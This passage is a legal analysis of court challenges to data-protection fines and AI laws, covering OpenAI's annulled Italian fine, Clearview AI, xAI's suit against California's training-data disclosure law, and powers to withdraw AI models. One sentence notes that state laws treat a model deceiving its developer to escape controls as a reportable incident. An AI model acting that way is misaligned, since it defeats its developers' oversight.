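TikTok has raised a more basic objection in a separate case, which the High Court allowed to go ahead in July 2025. It argues that fines of €485 million and €45 million are so severe that they amount to "criminal" or penal sanctions, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). If the courts agreed, the DPC might not be able to impose fines of this size without the safeguards of a criminal trial, and other companies would make the same argument about their own fines. The US Supreme Court has already restricted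 some agencies' power to impose fines through in-house judges, so the idea is not far-fetched, although Irish and EU law are different. EU law expressly requires national regulators to impose GDPR fines that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which makes it difficult to argue that a fine is unlawful just because it is large.

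## OpenAI and the Italian data protection authority

Amazon and TikTok each had a lead authority in the EU when their investigations began, but OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had no establishment in the EU, so any national privacy regulator could act against it in that regulator's country. Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and decided in November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million. By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, ruling that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator.

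### The block and what it changed

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision imposing the fine, the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. On 30 March 2023 the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

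On 11 April, the Garante suspended the order on nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and let them object to that use. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask users their age. It also had to run a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance with the Garante.

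OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. For the campaign, its chief technology officer gave a newspaper interview and the company bought space in two national papers. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not cleared any of this with the regulator first.

The block had more practical effect than anything the Garante did later. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to the Garante that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the regulator intervened.

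### The findings and the fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It split the fine into three parts:

| Finding | Reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified for training, poor transparency and no age checks | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before launch; its privacy policy was only in English and told non-users nothing; anyone could sign up without an age check | €9 million |
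| Unreported data breach | OpenAI told the Irish regulator about the bug but not the Garante | €320,000 |
| Disobeying the order to run a campaign | OpenAI had not agreed the content with the Garante | €5.68 million |

The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month publicity campaign.

On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI's earliest draft assessment of its legal basis dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after launch. It did not decide whether "legitimate interests" could justify training a model on personal data from the public web. The Garante thought that question belonged to Ireland because the training was continuing. It also sent Ireland the complaint that ChatGPT generates false information about people. So even if the fine had survived, it would have settled little about how developers may train their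 models.

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that putting a free, easy-to-use service online for the whole world shows an intention to offer it to Europeans. It also found that OpenAI had been seriously negligent. Luxembourg's decision against Amazon lacked this kind of finding on fault, but no court has tested whether the Garante's finding was sufficient.

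OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it sued in Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. Ireland had no such security during its cases. The court also confirmed that filing the lawsuit had automatically suspended the order to run a campaign.

### Why the court sent the case to Ireland

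The Tribunale di Roma (2026), or Court of Rome, announced its decision on 18 March 2026 and published its reasoning on 28 May. OpenAI had raised ten grounds. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first, about which authority was competent, and did not consider the other nine.

The outcome of the case depended on the order of events. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the block. Ireland's DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it decided on the fine.

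The GDPR does not say how the one-stop-shop works if a company creates its main EU establishment during an investigation, so Colla turned to a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. The opinion isn't binding, but she treated it as authoritative guidance. Under the opinion, such a company benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer the case to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante had not made one by 15 February 2024, so Colla held that it should have sent the file to Dublin immediately.

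The Garante thought this applied only to continuing infringements, citing the Board's statement that its opinion "mainly" concerned them. It had fined OpenAI only for infringements that it considered finished before 15 February 2024, when Ireland became the lead authority, and had referred the rest to Ireland.

Colla read "mainly" as meaning "not only". She thought the Board was just observing that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement. She added that a judge would have to examine the substance of each infringement to decide which authority could examine it, and that different authorities could end up handling parts of the same case. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

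The GDPR lets a national authority act alone in some situations, such as when a case affects people only in its own country or when people's rights need urgent protection. Colla found that none of these situations applied to the fine. She did not rule on the 2023 block, which the Garante imposed before OpenAI had any recognised establishment in the EU.

### Can a company change its regulator during an investigation?

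After this ruling, a company can apparently move a case to another country's authority by establishing itself there before the first authority makes its final decision. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) are not persuaded that the Garante lost its power over the case. They think this should depend on whether each infringement had ended or was still continuing. They also doubt that Ireland gained any power over what OpenAI did before 2024. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it can't cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If the Garante lost its power and Ireland gained none, there would be an "enforcement vacuum" in which no authority could punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

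Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid.

The data breach shows the problem most clearly. OpenAI had to report it by 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish subsidiary legally existed. It reported to the Irish regulator (DPC) by that deadline, apparently assuming that the DPC would tell the other regulators. It is hard to see why only Ireland should be able to punish a failure to inform Italy, and even Ireland may not have that power.

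Christakis and Monga also say that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. This is a little unfair, because Colla gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, although she did not apply it to each infringement. A 2024 report by the Board's ChatGPT taskforce gives them better support. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the report mentioned transferring proceedings to the lead authority when discussing infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

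There are good answers to the criticism too. Under the Garante's approach, oddly, a company that stopped breaking the law before moving to Ireland could face separate fines from every national authority, while one that carried on would face a single regulator. A clear cut-off date is also easier to apply. A company cannot switch regulators just by opening a letterbox company, since the Board requires a real and lasting establishment. The original authority also keeps some influence, because it can still object to the lead authority's draft decision.

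Little evidence suggests that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape the Garante. OpenAI said it was already setting up the subsidiary when the bug occurred. In December 2023 it also published a privacy policy due to take effect on 15 February 2024, so it had probably chosen that date before the Garante opened formal proceedings. But other companies will now know what such a move can achieve.

These answers justify letting the lead authority take over, but they don't show that it can punish earlier conduct. The GDPR doesn't address this, so both views are possible. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to decide. Until it does, the safest course for a national authority is to finish quickly. The Garante took ten days to block ChatGPT but 19 months to fine OpenAI, and it would have kept the case if it had issued the fine before mid-February 2024.

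### The appeal and the Irish regulator

PPC Land reported in early June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. No report of the case through mid-June mentions an appeal. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), published on 17 June, assumes that the DPC will take up the merits but mentions no Irish proceedings. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

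The DPC has moved faster against other AI developers:

- In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and more technical safeguards.
- In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month.

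Within months, both cases changed how a company trained its models, and they left the company no decision to overturn. But neither produced a fine or a ruling that other developers have to follow.

### Clearview AI and the limits of a foreign regulator's reach

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a face-recognition database. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back matching images. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of UK residents' data.

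Clearview argued that the Commissioner had no power over it. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against such fines, ruled in October 2023. At the time, Clearview's customers were all foreign police and national security bodies, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025). The tribunal accepted that data protection law can reach a foreign company that helps others monitor the behaviour of people in the UK. It still ruled for Clearview, because the law does not cover the activities of foreign states and the tribunal thought this exclusion protected the company serving them.

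The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview's own processing was related to monitoring people's behaviour, and that working for foreign governments did not put the company outside UK law. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains that immunity protects people who exercise a state's authority on its behalf, but does not cover commercial activities. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that sold its model only to another country's police.

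The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a ruling on whether Clearview had broken the law, but in December 2025 it gave the company permission to appeal first. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview told the judges that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). By then more than four years had passed since the fine, and no tribunal had ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law.

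EU regulators' decisions against Clearview have had little effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but none of the four countries appears to have collected its fine. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, pointing out that it had no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, accusing the company of ignoring the EU's decisions.

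### Who has power over a model that people use everywhere

Both companies built their products in the United States with data about people worldwide. The GDPR covers them if they offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour there, and so far the courts have mostly accepted this. The courts have disagreed about which regulator may use this power, and the Clearview case shows that a regulator with the power may still be unable to enforce a decision.

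The Garante had leverage over OpenAI because it could cut off the company's Italian users within days, and OpenAI changed its product to get them back. The Dutch regulator lacked that leverage over Clearview, which had no European customers to lose. A country that wanted to restrict a foreign AI model on safety grounds would be in the Garante's position if the developer sold to the public there, and closer to the Dutch regulator's if it did not. The country would also have little control over a model that anyone can download, because blocking the developer's service would not remove the copies.

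The one-stop-shop was meant to prevent the dozens of overlapping cases that can arise when each country acts on its own. But when one country handles the whole case, the others depend on how quickly it acts, and companies can influence which country that is. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by making the European Commission the supervisor of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't escape the Commission's supervision by opening an office in a different member state.

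## xAI and California's training-data disclosure law

OpenAI sued over a fine for its own conduct, but Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, sued in December 2025 over a law that covers nearly every company offering generative AI to Californians. No regulator had made a finding about xAI, so the judge had no regulator's reasoning to review, and the company had to argue that the law itself violates the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and the appeals court had not ruled by late November.

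### What the law requires

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their generative AI systems on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

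- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how they serve the system's purpose;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified them, and why;
- when the developer collected them and first used them;
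- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that it generated artificially.

The law covers free and paid systems released as far back as the start of 2022. It exempts models used only for security, operating aircraft, or national defence. Developers do not have to publish the data itself.

The law has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the state attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not said how detailed the required high-level summary must be.

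OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day. It said this summary disclosed none of its trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would disclose them.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argued that the details of its training data are trade secrets, and that forcing the company to publish them destroys their value.

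In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. But it accepted Monsanto's takings claim only for data submitted while federal law expressly guaranteed confidentiality. California never gave xAI such a guarantee. A company that proves a taking also normally gets compensation, not an order blocking the law.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles did not need to go that far. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. Appeals court precedent also requires a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that many developers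 use overlapping datasets, and said the differences matter competitively. It never alleged there that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

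A company has reason to be vague about its secrets in a public document. But courts let companies file confidential details under seal, so xAI can probably fix this problem later in the case.

The summary xAI has already posted is a bigger problem for its claim. If the attorney general accepts summaries as general as that one or OpenAI's, the law takes very little from anyone. xAI's claim is stronger if the state demands more, particularly for models trained before the law existed. Only xAI's early models fall in that group, since the company was founded in 2023.

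California also argued that an AI company should have expected closer regulation. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law requiring drug companies to explain price increases. The court held that companies in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect to keep such information secret. When the drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, xAI filed its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), pointing out that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation for decades, and Monsanto still won in part. This is a good answer, and generative AI was hardly regulated when xAI started.

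### Unclear wording

A law can be unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". It asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or had to list particular collections such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

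Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He thought the law's list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, though it is not exhaustive. He left some questions for later, including whether the law treats data for "training" differently from data for "development".

xAI was arguing both that nobody could tell how much detail the law demanded and that this detail would ruin it. The two claims can both be true, but guidance accepting short summaries would weaken both of them.

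### How much protection silence gets

Anthropic's free-speech claim against the Defense Department was about punishment for speaking. xAI's was about compelled disclosure, a legal duty to publish information. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and it covers companies and plain statements of fact. How well it protects them depends on which of three tests a court applies:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
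|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that force someone to speak | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

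The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to say whether clients who lost would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out.

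Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. The Supreme Court has usually described it as a rule for correcting misleading advertisements, but the Ninth Circuit held in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) that governments can also rely on it for other purposes, and several other appeals courts agree. The Supreme Court has also said it does not question long-accepted health and safety warnings. Even xAI conceded in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief that such warnings may fall under *Zauderer*, which helps anyone drafting AI safety rules.

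### The March ruling

Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, and xAI's brief cites the order with that date. Some press reports, including Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's, date the ruling to Thursday 5 March. PPC Land wrongly calls Zauderer the stricter of the two tests. Bernal chose the other test, which is harder for the state to meet.

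Bernal started from the rule in Stolfi that a requirement to speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought a training-data summary counted as commercial speech because it tells potential customers about a product, even though it is not an advertisement. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

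xAI said the law was really an attempt to influence what its models say, by exposing data that California considers biased. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the law itself restricted what data a company could use or what its model could say.

The judge said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the Zauderer standard, but he applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has so rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but that evidence might later show that the summaries had little use or that the law was broader than it needed to be. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech but had not shown that it was likely to win, as it must to get an injunction.

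The ruling is therefore only a prediction, and both sides can still bring evidence. This gives California an advantage over an agency defending an order, which normally has to rely on the record it had when it decided.

### The appeal

xAI appealed within two weeks. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

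The main dispute is over the meaning of "commercial speech". xAI argues that the term covers only speech that does no more than propose a sale, so a company that wants to say nothing is not engaging in it. If the court agrees, strict scrutiny would apply and California would probably lose.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, noted that xAI had cut the word "usually" from its main quotation, in which the Supreme Court described how commercial speech is "usually defined." The group also pointed out that food companies would rather not disclose saturated fat, and nobody thinks this makes nutrition labels unconstitutional. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

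The nonprofit wants the court to apply Zauderer. California's argument supports this in substance, since the attorney general called the required information "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually litigates against government restrictions on speech, also supports a relaxed test for accurate product information, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

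xAI's best argument is that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no obvious limit. Nearly any fact about a product could interest some buyer. By this reasoning, xAI says, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. If the state's interest is simply that customers should have information, then a law forcing companies to publish information will always advance it. Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point in 2014, when he was an appeals court judge.

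California can answer this by relying on more specific interests. Parents may want to know whether a developer used datasets that contained images of child abuse, and artists may want to know whether it used their work. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an AI policy group that backs the law, adds a safety reason. Removing certain material from training data may be the best protection against people using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. AB 2013 doesn't directly require developers to disclose this, but a developer's description of how it cleaned its data might reveal it.

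The Supreme Court may settle the matter first. In the drug companies' case against Oregon, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, their petition asks the justices to reconsider both the free-speech test and the treatment of trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views, which it does in only about a dozen cases a year. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) takes this as a sign that the justices are interested. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 would survive a reversal because the Ninth Circuit's older cases on product disclosures also support it. That is true only if the justices rule narrowly. If they confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, the older cases would no longer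 support AB 2013 either.

### X Corp. v. Bonta and the line between facts and opinions

xAI also relies on a case that its sister company, the social network X, won against California. A 2022 state law, AB 587, made social media companies report to the attorney general whether and how they moderated certain kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. On 4 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. Judge Milan Smith accepted that the government has a reasonable interest in transparency, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, but held that this had to yield to the Constitution.

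The court objected to AB 587's use of the state's own list of controversial categories. To answer, a company had to say what it counted as hate speech or disinformation and whether it thought anyone should remove it, which meant giving opinions on heated political questions. The court did not object to making a company publish its existing rules, and said that a platform's current terms of service may well be commercial speech.

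AB 2013 mostly asks for facts, such as when a company collected its data and whether it paid for it. xAI points to two exceptions, which require developers to explain how their datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the reasons developers clean data are not controversial. That is usually true, since most cleaning removes duplicates and broken files. But a developer that filtered out material it considered hateful or politically slanted would have to explain that choice, and its explanation would closely resemble the answers AB 587 required. A court could block those two requirements and leave the rest in place.

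In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked part of a California climate disclosure law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but paused the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, while reporting indirect emissions and financial risk depends much more on estimates and predictions.

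### Safety frameworks, test results and incidents

Laws such as California's SB 53 make AI developers publish information about safety, and Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments would threaten them too. Judging by the cases so far, the risk varies a lot between the different things a law might require:

| What the developer must do | Closest comparison | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the safety framework it already uses | Existing terms of service in X Corp. | Low |
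| Publish what tests it ran and the scores | A company's own emissions; most of AB 2013 | Low |
| Report specified incidents, such as the theft of a model | Ordinary reports to regulators | Low |
| Estimate the chance that its model causes a catastrophe | Climate-related financial risk | Fairly high |
| Explain its policy on controversial topics chosen by the state | AB 587 | High |
| Display a warning written by the government | Cancer warnings on weedkiller | Depends on the state of the science |

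In the weedkiller case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), California wanted sellers of glyphosate to warn customers about cancer. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the warning as uncontroversial because reputable scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. AI researchers also disagree about many risks, so a law that made developers describe their models as dangerous could fail in the same way. Requiring a test score avoids this problem, because a developer can accurately report that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions while disputing what the score means.

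Safety frameworks are harder to classify as fact or opinion. A company's statement that it will not release a model that scores above a certain threshold is a fact about its policy, but its reasons for choosing that threshold are partly opinion. A law that requires companies to disclose their thresholds and the results of applying them should be easier to defend than one that requires companies to justify those thresholds.

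The justification is often what regulators need most. They could ask for it in a confidential report, which would also reduce the trade-secret problem. Bernal's order distinguished duties to report to the government from duties to speak to the public, and started from a stricter standard for the second. Confidentiality is important because AB 587 also required companies to report to a state official and still failed in court.

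Developers would struggle to argue that basic safety disclosures are a heavy burden, because the largest developers already publish them. xAI released a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It published a safety framework on 30 December, the same day as its training-data summary. Voluntary publication doesn't settle the free-speech question, because a company can still object to being forced to publish.

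### Other suits against state AI laws

The federal government may also take states to court over their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to do so. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law that aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about things like jobs and loans.

xAI has sued to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to create realistic sexualised images. In September 2026, a federal judge refused for the second time to block the law. The judge found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing these images.

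The judge also counted xAI's timing against it. The company had sued almost three months after the law passed and only days before it took effect, and the judge thought a company that really feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. In California, xAI sued even later, 15 months after the governor signed AB 2013 and three days before it took effect.

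## Which AI safety decisions can be taken to court

xAI sued over what developers must publish and what they may let users create. Taking a dangerous model off the market requires a stronger power, and in December 2026 few governments clearly had one. The European Commission has it under the EU's AI Act. California can sue a developer for a penalty but cannot block its model, and New York will be in the same position from January 2027. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 by using export rules, which Congress has largely exempted from court review. Three bills in Congress would create an explicit federal power, but none is law.

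| Power | Who decides | What the decision can do | Where the company can contest it | Does it bind during the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines | General Court, then Court of Justice | Yes, unless a judge suspends it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A judge, after the state attorney general sues | Penalties of up to $1 million (California) or $3 million (New York) per violation | In the same lawsuit | The company owes nothing until it loses |
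| US export controls | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Federal court, on very limited grounds | Yes |
| US pre-release framework | Nobody, formally | Give the government early access | Probably nowhere | Not legally |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | Commerce Secretary | Suspend a model for 45 or 90 days | Agency hearing, then federal court in Washington | Probably, unless a judge suspends it |

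### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Only the Commission enforces these rules, and its enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

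The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, and can argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act uses the same word, so the ruling against ByteDance is probably a good guide to how strong the arguments have to be and how hard it is to add evidence later.

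Computing power is a rougher measure than ByteDance's user numbers, because an inefficient developer can pass the threshold with a mediocre model. Such a developer could cite test results showing that its model is well behind the best ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

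Once a model is covered, the Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures against a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so judges would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder step.

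The Act lets the Commission "request" these measures. A court would very likely treat such a request as a binding decision that the developer can challenge, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

No court has reviewed these powers yet. The most useful precedent may be *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), about an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The EU banned it for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Pfizer had also asked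 the court to suspend the ban during the case, but the judge refused because he put public health ahead of the company's losses.

A developer would argue that the Pfizer precedent is limited to public health, where the EU treaties require a high level of protection, and that nobody has measured AI risks as carefully as antibiotic resistance. Still, the Pfizer standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than the standard in Intel's case, because a competition authority has to prove that a company broke the law.

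A fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the Commission cannot easily overlook fault as Luxembourg's regulator did with Amazon. The EU courts have full control over the amount, as they do in competition cases.

### California and New York

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly chosen disclosure rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American example.

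SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. The state's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor.

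Because the state has to sue, courts don't defer to its judgment, but it can present new evidence, as the FTC could in its case against Meta. The developer pays no penalty until it loses.

The definitions affect what the state would have to prove. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a "single incident". A model that helped thousands of criminals each do a little harm might fall outside that definition. The laws also count some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as critical incidents, and a developer could dispute whether its model did so.

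California would most easily win a case against a developer that didn't follow its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53. The developer cannot call the standard arbitrary, because it wrote the standard itself. Being held to their own frameworks gives developers a reason to write vague ones. They can also change a framework at any time, as long as they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

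### Export controls and Anthropic's two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred anyone who is not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

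The order lasted 18 days and took effect faster than almost any other decision against a technology company, but its legal basis was much weaker. Lawfare notes that the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. In its view, how far those controls reach depends on whether they cover only the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or also its output.

Export law can apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Claude never receives the model itself, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the rules a strained fit. The government could argue that foreigners might obtain dangerous answers, but those answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Department's position is that potential access is not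 a release. Officials could in principle have put the models on the list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created the right category.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

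In most fields, a company could raise these objections in court by claiming that the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prevents this by exempting decisions under the export laws from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let courts review agency action. A company therefore cannot use the argument that won for Xiaomi and WuXi, that officials gave poor reasons or misread the evidence. The Act also exempts these decisions from the duty to consult the public before making rules.

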